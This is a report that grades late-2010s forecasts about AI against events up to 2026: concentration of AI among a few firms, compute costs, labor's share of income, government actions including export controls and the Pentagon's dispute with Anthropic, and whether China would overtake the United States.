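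Some of the money came from companies on Hogarth's list. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, described what the two companies had at stake in the offering. They also rent Anthropic much of its compute, so they gain from its success as both shareholders and suppliers. That does not by itself give them control. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its strategic business partners. A company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the board.

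Three of the seven, Amazon, Google and Facebook (now Meta), therefore remain central. Google and Meta also earn a great deal of money from AI that isn't counted in estimates of the generative AI market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both companies attribute recent advertising growth to advances in AI, though neither publishes a figure. Hogarth was right that a handful of companies would take most of the gains, but he named only some of them. His point about countries has held, since none of the companies that later joined the leaders came from a third country.

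### What it costs to compete

Hogarth was more hopeful that smaller states could afford the compute. He wrote that the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, which was small beside government budgets, so "in theory" Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete head to head with the United States and China.

His figure stayed roughly right for about five years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, or about 90 times its 2023 spending. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

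In 2018, when Britain's AI plan was worth £600 million over several years, Hogarth asked readers to imagine the country spending something closer to its annual defense budget of £45 billion, about $60 billion at the time. He meant this to be a startling amount for a government. Eight years later, one company spent about that much on compute.

Because he wrote "in theory," the fact that no smaller state tried doesn't count against his claim. A rich country could still, in theory, divert its defense budget to AI, but his reason was that the cost was small for a government, and that is no longer true. He could have seen this coming, because in the same paragraph he cited an OpenAI analysis of how fast the compute behind AI was growing. He compared one year's costs with one year's budgets and did not project the growth forward.

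Money might not have been enough anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI signed so many contracts in early 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent, and a government starting then would have had to compete for the same chips. Hogarth also thought smaller countries could gain ground through talent, where Britain and Canada did far better than their size would suggest. DeepMind's researchers are still in London, but Google owns the company.

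### Whether concentration is loosening

Some evidence suggests that control of AI is loosening. The two companies with the highest revenue from generative AI were both absent from Hogarth's list, and the lead passed from one to the other within three years, which would be unusual for a monopoly. Axios warned in June that Anthropic might not keep the lead either, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion to expand. The gap in compute between OpenAI and DeepMind is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Most AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, which leaves room for others, and models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are not far behind in quality.

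Skeptics can accept all of this and still argue that new developers can enter the market without making ownership of compute less concentrated. Both newcomers rent nearly all their compute, mainly from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with compute and owns part of it. The five big owners' share of compute rose by eight percentage points in under two years, even as competition grew among the models they host.

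The developers may also be about to consolidate. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of what happens if they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

That gives about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI calls the calculation naïve, and the growth could not last long without an enormous increase in chip production. But one rival has already begun supplying the leaders. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis, and part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year.

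Much of the disagreement is about whether a new company could still do what Anthropic did. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, much of which lenders agreed to before revenue surged. Lenders will apparently back a developer well ahead of its earnings, which is encouraging for new companies. But Anthropic already had a leading model by then, and it had entered the market in 2023, when its compute for the whole year cost $433 million. No company has yet shown that it can start from nothing at 2026 prices.

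The largest AI developers are also beginning to own the computing infrastructure they used to rent. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes them as becoming owners of infrastructure on the scale of the big cloud companies. That would make them less dependent on Amazon or Google, and it would make it more expensive for other companies to compete at their level.

### An insight or the lion's share of compute

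Bostrom considered a more extreme kind of concentration, in which one developer gets far enough ahead to dominate. A company or small group might find a critical algorithmic breakthrough that made AI dramatically more general and efficient, or it might control "the lion's share" of the world's computing power. He thought a breakthrough was the more likely route because compute was fairly widely distributed, including between countries, and anyone with money could buy it. Insights were lumpier, and a single group could keep one to itself.

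Neither of the two events whose chances Bostrom compared has happened, so his comparison can't be graded. Google holds a quarter of the world's compute, the largest share, and rents much of it to other companies. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the most influential algorithmic advance of the period and the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its business on it.

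Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue after ending the previous year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, so something other than the number of chips must have mattered. Better methods for coding are probably part of the answer, as is Anthropic's early focus on business customers. This slightly favors Bostrom's view, though a lead that shrinks within a few months is far from domination.

His reasons have held up only in part. Money can still buy compute, as Anthropic showed, but compute is less widely spread than he suggested. Five companies from one country own 71 percent of it. He also treated insight and compute as separate routes, but they have become hard to separate because a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas. Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to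 the final training of its models.

Bostrom himself gave a reason to expect large groups to find more of the insights when research is secret. In a footnote he offered a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at rate r per year. A group of n researchers that works for y years and shares nothing with outsiders then has this chance of finding all of them:

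chance = (1 − e^(−rny))^k

If r times y is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding a particular idea, and a group of ten has about 63 percent. The group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed if one idea is enough, and about 290 times as likely if three are needed. In this model, insight and compute both favor big developers, and a small group has its best chance when research is public and only one idea is still missing.

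### Dependence on two countries

Hogarth quoted a forecast by Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had previously worked at Google China. Lee predicted that if most countries could not tax "ultra-profitable" AI companies to support workers who lost their jobs, they would have to bargain with whichever country supplied most of their AI software, China or the United States. They would become "that country's economic dependent", taking welfare subsidies in exchange for letting the supplier's companies keep profiting from their people. Hogarth thought this would amount to a new kind of colonialism. He saw an early sign of it in Zimbabwe's agreement to send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk in return for facial recognition technology.

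Most countries other than the United States and China do depend on foreign suppliers for AI. They buy their leading models from American companies, which also own most of the compute behind those models, even when the data centers are in other countries. Openly downloadable models, many of them Chinese, reduce this dependence because buyers can run them without the developer's permission, but they come from the same two countries.

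The welfare bargain Lee predicted has not appeared. He made it depend on AI companies earning huge profits that other governments could not tax, and on workers needing support. Those profits had barely begun by 2026, when Anthropic had only recently started making money. Lee deserves credit for predicting the dependence, but it is too early to judge his prediction about subsidies. His argument also assumes that countries have nothing else to bargain with, but he gave no reason to rule out access to their markets, energy or land for data centers.

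### Labor's share of income

Concentration matters partly because it affects how much income goes to workers. Dafoe wrote that labor's share of national incomes was already falling, that AI was likely to make this worse, and that the share should keep shrinking with human-level AI. He suggested two causes: AI would replace middle-class jobs with lower-paid ones, and the growth of "superstar" firms, which earn a lot with few workers, was plausibly pushing the share down.

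Labor's share of income in the United States began a long decline around 2000, and by the third quarter of 2026 employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. Extending the existing trend in 2018 would have produced the same forecast. You and Bye estimate that the generative AI market is about a thousandth of world output. That is too small for AI companies' own profits to explain much, though AI could still have a larger effect through the firms that use it. Anthropic does resemble a superstar firm, with revenue of about $14 million per employee in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate.

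The construction boom may have lowered labor's share of income without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, and chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Klein calculates that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double its 2009 to 2024 average. As that equipment ages, a growing part of income goes to replacing it, and labor's share shrinks. Someone would have to separate this effect from displaced workers and rising profits before crediting Dafoe with the mechanism.

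### Claims table

None of these claims includes a date, so none can be graded on timing. Hogarth's statement about the seven companies and the two countries is split into two rows because its parts received different grades.

| Claim | Author and year | Kind of reasoning | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If returns to scale persist, a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services worldwide | Dafoe, 2018 | Extension of a measured trend | Held | Ungradeable | Partly held: high research costs mattered, but serving customers was expensive and user data did not protect the leader |
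| Seven named companies dominate the gains from machine learning | Hogarth, 2018 | Extension of a measured trend | Partly held: few companies, but two of the leaders were not on the list | Ungradeable | Ungradeable: no reason given |
| Only the United States and China have AI champions | Hogarth, 2018 | Extension of a measured trend | Held | Ungradeable | Ungradeable: no general reason given |
| Compute is cheap enough for smaller states to compete, in theory | Hogarth, 2018 | Extension of a measured trend, but of its level and not its growth | Failed | Ungradeable | Failed: costs rose about 90-fold at one company in three years |
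| One group is likelier to gain a large lead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by holding most of the world's compute | Bostrom, 2017 | Expert judgment | Ungradeable: neither has happened | Ungradeable | Partly held: money still buys compute, but ownership is narrow |
| Most countries will become economic dependents of the United States or China | Kai-Fu Lee, quoted by Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Partly held: dependence on suppliers, no welfare bargain | Ungradeable | Ungradeable: its conditions have not been met |
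| AI will push down labor's share of income | Dafoe, 2018 | Extension of a measured trend | Held in the United States | Ungradeable | Ungradeable: cause unsettled |

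## What role governments would take

A government can deal with powerful AI companies in at least five ways. It can fund research, buy AI for its own agencies, set rules, protect national firms from foreign buyers and rivals, or own companies and direct what they do. By 2026 the US government was doing all five. It held shares in the chipmaker Intel, licensed Nvidia's exports to China, and bought AI from Anthropic until a dispute over how the military could use it. The late-2010s writers predicted protection best. They underrated a government's power as a customer, and some expected too much public money because they compared AI with wartime projects.

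### Hogarth's nine actions

Hogarth listed nine state actions, from the most common to the rarest and most drastic, and expected governments to take the drastic ones much more often. A fair period for testing his phrase "the next few years" is from June 2018, when he posted the essay, to the end of 2023. The strongest case for several of the actions came after 2023.

| Action on the list | Strongest later case |
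|---|---|
| Pay for AI research | US federal funding for AI research rose substantially in the years before 2021 |
| Set standards and rules that suit the state | China's 2023 rules for generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values" |
| Subsidize venture capital | In 2025 China announced a state-backed fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) |
| Invest directly in key companies | In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel |
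| Become a key customer | In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Block foreign takeovers | A 2021 British law lets ministers stop or undo takeovers on security grounds, with AI among its listed sectors |
| Block foreign investment | A US law of August 2018 extended security reviews to some minority stakes |
| Block partnerships with foreign companies | Since January 2025 US Treasury rules have barred some American investments and joint ventures in Chinese AI and chips |
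| Nationalize key AI companies | None |

Governments did become more active at the bottom of the list, but Hogarth was partly extending a trend that had begun before he wrote. He noted that France had announced controls in January 2018 on foreign takeovers of AI companies and that American reviewers were stopping more Chinese deals.

He also forecast, more specifically, that political leaders would ask whether to block or even reverse acquisitions of important AI start-ups. Britain passed its law within three years. In November 2022 ministers used it to make Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had bought the year before. That reversed an acquisition, though of a factory and not an AI start-up. The law would not have done everything he wanted, because ministers can use it only to protect national security, and his complaint about DeepMind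 was largely that Britain had lost an economic asset.

No government had nationalized a leading AI company by December 2026. The U.S. government's purchase of Intel shares shows that a government can own part of a company with little control over it. The government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion, and paid mostly with subsidies it had already promised Intel for building chip factories. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy up to 5 percent more at $20 a share if Intel's holding in its own chipmaking business falls below 51 percent, which discourages Intel from selling its factories. The shares were worth more than $40 billion by July 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美政府企業持股規模擴大 英特爾部位市值逾400億美元* (吳, 2026).

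In 2021 the Chinese government gained more control over ByteDance, which owns TikTok, through a small investment. A state-backed investor took 1 percent of the company's main Chinese unit and received a board seat. Hogarth had mentioned talk of such "special management shares" in 2018.

The Intel deal is the largest of many in the United States. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counted 37 deals that involved ownership between January 2025 and July 2026, worth $27.6 billion in total. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) counted about 30 and found that they appeared in no budget document and had no watchdog. Many of the deals concern minerals, energy or manufacturing, so they show that the government has become more willing to own stakes in companies generally, and AI is only part of the reason.

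*AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, a 2018 essay from the Russian International Affairs Council based on more than twenty national AI plans, made a stronger forecast than Hogarth's. It used "AI nationalization" to mean that governments would pool their resources and goals with those of private companies, and predicted that this would most likely lead to the worldwide triumph of China's model of relations between state and business. Washington moved some way toward pooling, through contracts and shares, but American AI companies were still independent enough in 2026 to refuse a government demand and then sue.

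Hogarth's list also has two large gaps. It leaves out export controls, which became the most important American measure against a rival's AI industry. Nearly all nine actions on it are ways for a state to help, keep or take over its own companies, and none covers a government punishing one of its leading AI companies, as the United States did to Anthropic.

### The Manhattan Project as a forecast

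Hogarth thought governments would spend far more on AI once they understood what was at stake. His model was the Manhattan Project, which had no employees in 1941 but within three years had spent $25 billion in 2016 dollars and employed more than 100,000 people. If states moved like that again, he wrote, investment in AI research and commercialization "could be 10-100X what it is today". For comparison, he cited a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, and a US government figure of $1.2 billion for unclassified AI research that year.

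Public money did grow. Congress set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidize chip factories, and the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI in its 2026 budget. Neither figure is directly comparable with the $1.2 billion, since the chip subsidies were for far more than AI and the Pentagon's request includes drones and other equipment. The chip subsidies alone match the cost of the Manhattan Project in dollars.

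Government projects look small beside private spending. The Manhattan Project would cost about $34 billion in today's money, less than the annual rate at which Anthropic alone was spending on compute by late 2026. Klein puts American business spending on computing and data centers at 2.5 percent of output, which is roughly $800 billion a year. About half of that is growth beyond the usual share of the economy. If AI accounts for most of the extra $400 billion, spending has risen 13 to 20 times from McKinsey's 2016 estimate. The extra spending is also about three times the share of national output that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, roughly 0.4 percent.

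Investment reached the lower part of Hogarth's range without the state program that was supposed to cause it. His estimate was conditional on that program, so it can't be graded, but the comparison behind it was misleading. In 1942 nobody could sell enriched uranium to the public, so only a government had a reason to pay for the plants that made it. AI companies could sell their product to millions of customers and borrow against future sales.

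The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report by Allen and Chan, noted that private funding for AI was far larger than the US government's. Assuming that this would continue would have produced a better forecast than an analogy with the atomic bomb.

### Antitrust cases against Google and Amazon

Hogarth predicted that antitrust action against Google and Amazon would not happen, "because for now Washington will care more about strengthening its hand against China". As support, he cited Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

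The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, 28 months after the essay, over its dominance in search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law to keep its monopoly. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and restricted the contracts that had made its search engine the default on other companies' devices. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The department sued Google again in January 2023 over online advertising, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of that market. The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 for allegedly using illegal tactics to keep a monopoly in online retail. The judge scheduled that trial for February 2027.

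Hogarth was right that the US government would care about China. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon less than a year later. The Google search antitrust case began under Trump, went to trial under Biden and continued after Trump returned to office.

Hogarth mistakenly treated Washington as one decision-maker. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a later GovAI report, lists the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, private litigants and ultimately the Supreme Court as the parties that decide antitrust matters. It also explains that law and tradition strongly constrain any attempt to use antitrust for national security. A president worried about China could not easily stop the judge, the states or an independent commission. Hogarth had himself quoted the oil historian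 Daniel Yergin on how Washington had at different times championed and attacked the big American oil companies, and this analogy suggested that it would do both to the technology companies.

Concern for American AI may have softened the remedies. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, because a forced sale might have unintended effects on a changing industry. This effect is much weaker than the one he predicted.

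### Export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded the limits in both of its main tests, one for how fast a chip calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its leading chip that calculated as fast as the original but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department removed the data-exchange test, so slowing a chip's data exchange no longer avoided the rule.

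The government later made money from the trade it had restricted. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than those it had been allowed to sell to China, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. Whatever their effect on China's position in AI, the controls gave Washington a say over which countries could buy the main input to AI and on what terms. Officials could do this without owning a chipmaker or running a laboratory, so a government that wanted such power in 2018 did not need anything as drastic as the last item on Hogarth's list.

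### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested against work on "warfare technologies". Hogarth described this as a sign of tension between companies and states. Google wasn't blacklisted for its decision, but Anthropic faced much harsher consequences when it refused a Pentagon demand in 2026.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the military used the model.

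In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defense.

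Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivery. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but held that the wider punishment was illegal.

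In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law 2–1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April, after weighing financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

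The dispute shows why the government's role as a customer deserved more attention. Hogarth put it in the middle of his list, as one of the ways a state supports its champions. But a government can also threaten to stop buying from a company, and to make its thousands of other suppliers stop too. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. This power doesn't require new legislation, although the California ruling shows that courts can limit it.

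### Whether governments would take control of research

In 2018, Dafoe suggested that governments might go further. If general AI came to look like a critical military or economic asset, he thought it "possible" that the state would try to control research, close it to outsiders and "securitize" it (treat it as a matter of national security). That claim is too hedged to grade. He made a firmer claim nearby, that once AI gives a strategic military benefit, security concerns will probably dominate economic ones, or at least "heavily shape" them.

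The second half of that claim has held. The government justified the chip controls on military grounds, though they cost American companies sales in a large market. The appeals court gave a military argument more weight than a leading AI company's financial losses. But the H200 decision suggests that security did not always come first, since Trump relaxed a security measure in return for revenue.

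The Anthropic dispute is weaker evidence for state control of research than it looks. The Pentagon wanted to decide how it could use a finished product. It did not ask to choose what Anthropic studied, classify its papers or take over its laboratories. Companies still train the leading models. During the litigation, the government was also discussing with Anthropic how to work together on Mythos, one of the company's newest models.

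On October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the Washington Examiner reported that month. The announcement points toward closer government involvement, and the choice of an intelligence official fits Dafoe's expectation about security. After two months, it is too early to tell whether the task force will direct any research.

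The other event was at Nvidia, where chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November after press reports about his personal conduct raised security questions. The board reinstated him on November 23. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited US government input when it said his return posed no national security risk. Trump claimed credit, but that doesn't establish that he made the decision. Even so, the board of the most important AI chip company sought or accepted the government's view on who should run it, and no law on Hogarth's or Dafoe's list required that.

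### What Allen and Chan took from older technologies

Allen and Chan looked for lessons in four earlier technologies that had transformed national security: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber operations and biotechnology. Their first lesson was that radical technology produces radical policy ideas. They wrote that governments would consider extraordinary measures, "perhaps as radical" as those of the early nuclear decades, and that some would enact them.

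The first part of the claim has held. American officials considered compelling a company to supply its AI and tried to exclude the same company from the defense economy. Nothing by 2026 was as radical as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which the US government owned the country's fissile material and treated information about making nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone produced it. This counts only slightly against the claim, which included the word "perhaps".

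Allen and Chan drew their second lesson from aircraft. Governments agreed in 1899 to ban bombing from the air, but soon abandoned their restraint and fought an air war in the First World War. Allen and Chan inferred that preventing wider military use of AI was probably impossible, and that governments should aim to manage it safely. Their prediction that wider use could not be prevented has clearly held. When one supplier objected to two military uses, Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

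Their remaining lessons are mostly advice. They argued that governments must promote and restrain commercial technology at the same time, citing the Nene jet engine, which Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it for the fighters that American pilots later faced in Korea. Washington's treatment of Nvidia, which it has both championed and restricted, follows that advice closely. They also recommended dedicated organizations for AI safety, and argued that a country's interests can change with a technology, as when the United States gave up its biological weapons once such weapons became cheaper and simpler for others to make.

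Of the four comparisons, aerospace best matched the government's role. Private companies build military aircraft, the government is a dominant customer, and exports need its permission. AI companies differ because most of their sales are to civilians, which gives them more freedom to refuse the government. The nuclear comparison, which also informed Hogarth's spending forecast, was the least accurate because it led people to expect a state monopoly.

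### Ten policy levers

A policy lever is a power that a government can use on AI developers. In March 2021, more than a year after the late 2010s ended, Fischer and colleagues, including Dafoe, published a review of American levers that ranked ten by how likely the government was to use each for explicit national security purposes. They considered only formal powers under existing law that act directly on people and companies in the United States.

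| Lever, in their order | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2021 | What had happened by December 2026 | Grade for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | In use, more likely | Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI in 2026 | Held |
| Foreign investment restrictions | In use, more likely | A 2022 presidential order told reviewers to consider American leadership in AI | Held |
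| Export controls | In use, more likely | Chip controls from October 2022 | Held |
| Visa vetting | In limited use, more plausible | In 2025 the State Department said it would revoke visas of some Chinese students in "critical fields" | Held |
| Expanded visa pathways | Major reforms unlikely | No major expansion, and a $100,000 fee on new petitions for skilled-worker visas from 2025 | Held |
| Secrecy orders on patents | Perhaps in isolated use; extensive use highly unlikely without a crisis | The orders on AI, if any, are secret | Ungradeable |
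| Screening papers before publication | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns | Concerns rose; no general screening publicly known | Ungradeable |
| Defense Production Act | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns | Concerns rose; Biden used it in 2023 and Hegseth threatened to in 2026 | Ungradeable |
| Antitrust | Unlikely for security reasons | Cases against Google and Amazon rested on ordinary competition law | Held |
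| Classifying research from its creation | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns | Concerns rose; no such rule | Ungradeable |

None of the ten judgments failed, but that is less impressive than it looks. The top three levers were already in use, so their continued use was easy to predict. Three of the judgments near the bottom applied only if security concerns did not rise much. That condition was reasonable, but security concerns did rise, and the three judgments included no forecast for that case.

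The report ranked the Defense Production Act eighth among its levers. It found it "difficult to imagine why and how" the government would apply the law to AI at the time, but suggested that the law might one day be used to prioritize making special chips. In October 2023, 31 months later, Biden used it to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, before anyone is known to have used the seventh-ranked lever. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a year later Hegseth considered using the same law to remove a company's restrictions on how the military used its model. Neither case involved the supply of chips.

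Some omissions fell outside the report's scope, because the government's part in the Nvidia decision was informal and the 2022 chip subsidies needed a new law. The power to exclude a supplier as a security risk was formal, direct and already law in 2021, but it is missing from the list of ten, which Fischer and colleagues said was not exhaustive. Their summary described the 2001 Microsoft case as the government's last major antitrust action against a large software company, although the Justice Department had sued Google five months before the report came out.

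### Claims table

The last row covers a report published after 2019, so it doesn't count toward the late-2010s record.

| Claim | Author and year | Kind of reasoning | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State action will shift toward the drastic end of a nine-item list | Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Partly held: more blocking and some share purchases, no nationalization | Partly held: blocking by 2023, the Intel stake in 2025 | Held: governments cited security and economic stakes |
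| Leaders will ask whether to block or reverse takeovers of key AI start-ups | Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Held | Held: British law in 2021 | Partly held: the law covers security, not economic loss |
| Antitrust action against Google and Amazon will not materialize | Hogarth, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Failed | Ungradeable: no end date | Failed: concern about China did not stop the cases |
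| Governments will spend far more on AI | Hogarth, 2018 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Partly held: budgets grew, but private spending grew far more | Ungradeable | Partly held: security was one motive among several |
| If states spend as they did on the Manhattan Project, AI investment could rise 10 to 100 times | Hogarth, 2018 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Ungradeable: condition not met, though private money raised investment more than tenfold | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
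| Governments will pool AI resources and goals with private companies | Russian International Affairs Council, 2018 | Reliance on a stated plan | Partly held: contracts and shares, but companies can still refuse | Ungradeable | Ungradeable: several causes |
| Once AI has strategic military value, security will likely dominate or heavily shape economic decisions | Dafoe, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Held, for "heavily shape" | Ungradeable | Held: officials gave military reasons for the chip controls |
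| The state may try to control, close and securitize AI research | Dafoe, 2018 | Argument from incentives | Ungradeable: "possible" | Ungradeable | Ungradeable |
| Governments will consider, and some will enact, extraordinary measures | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Held, though short of the nuclear precedent | Ungradeable | Held: officials cited AI's military importance |
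| Preventing wider military use of AI is probably impossible | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Analogy with an earlier technology | Held | Ungradeable | Held: the military wanted the technology too much to accept a supplier's limits |
| Ten American policy levers, ranked by likelihood of use | Fischer and colleagues, 2021 | Expert judgment | Partly held: the order was right except for the Defense Production Act | Ungradeable | Ungradeable: the ranking gives no single cause |

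## Whether China would overtake the United States

American officials restricted chip exports partly because they feared that China would take the lead in AI. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, made the most quoted forecast of this at a CNAS conference in November 2017. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said. He predicted that China would be better than the United States by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030.

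### What Schmidt forecast

The dates Schmidt listed came from the national AI plan that China published in July 2017, as he reminded the audience right afterward. His own estimate was slower. According to the edited transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain the dominant player in five years. Schmidt assumed that the American lead would last that long while China caught up "extremely quickly", so that the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly" by late 2022. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

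Reporters turned this into several different forecasts. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, presents the Chinese timetable as his own. The article quotes him as saying that the American lead would continue for five years "and then" China would catch up. Military Times reported that he predicted parity within the five years, which is closer to the transcript. Both Military Times and *Google Exec*, a Military.com report, made the forecast conditional, saying that China would pull ahead unless America changed course. Schmidt did not say "unless" when he discussed the plan, but the condition is a fair reading because he went on to ask for a national strategy, more money for research and visas for foreign scientists.

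The grade depends on how Schmidt's claim is read. If the dates were his own forecast, it was wrong for both 2020 and 2025. If he was only summarizing the plan, he made no forecast, and only the accuracy of his summary can be graded. If he meant that China would pull ahead unless the United States acted, the 2020 part was still wrong, since by his own account the United States had not yet done enough. In September 2020, Fortune (2020) quoted him warning that "if we don't act now", Americans would wonder in 10 or 20 years how they had missed it. The 2025 part of this conditional reading can't be graded, because by then Washington had imposed chip controls and subsidized chip factories. His five-year estimate did best. The United States was still ahead in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, though the word "possibly" means the part about parity could not be wrong.

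### What China's plan promised

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan in English. Schmidt's summary is close for 2020 and 2030 but much too strong for 2025.

| Year | Goal in the plan | Schmidt's summary | Target for the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | Caught up | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" lead the world | Better than us | More than 400 billion yuan |
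| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; China is the main center of AI innovation | Dominate the industries | More than 1 trillion yuan |

The 2025 goal was modest. The plan said that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition in 2017, so by its own account China had met the wording of the goal eight years early. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. American readers tended to overlook these qualifications. In December 2017, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* described the plan as announcing that China would lead the world in AI by 2025.

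Whether China met its output targets depends on which companies count as AI companies. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Dafoe's center who translated many Chinese policy documents, called the line between core AI and related industries fuzzy. He cited two estimates of the money Chinese AI companies had raised, $2.6 billion and $9.6 billion. Because the estimates differ so much, meeting an output target is weak evidence of whether China had caught up.

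### Ding's index and Hogarth's weakest link

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) aimed to correct the impression that China was winning. He built an index from four drivers of AI development and scored each country by its share of the world total. For hardware, for example, he averaged a country's share of semiconductor production and its share of financing for makers of one type of chip.

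| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial activity | 25.9 | 41.1 |
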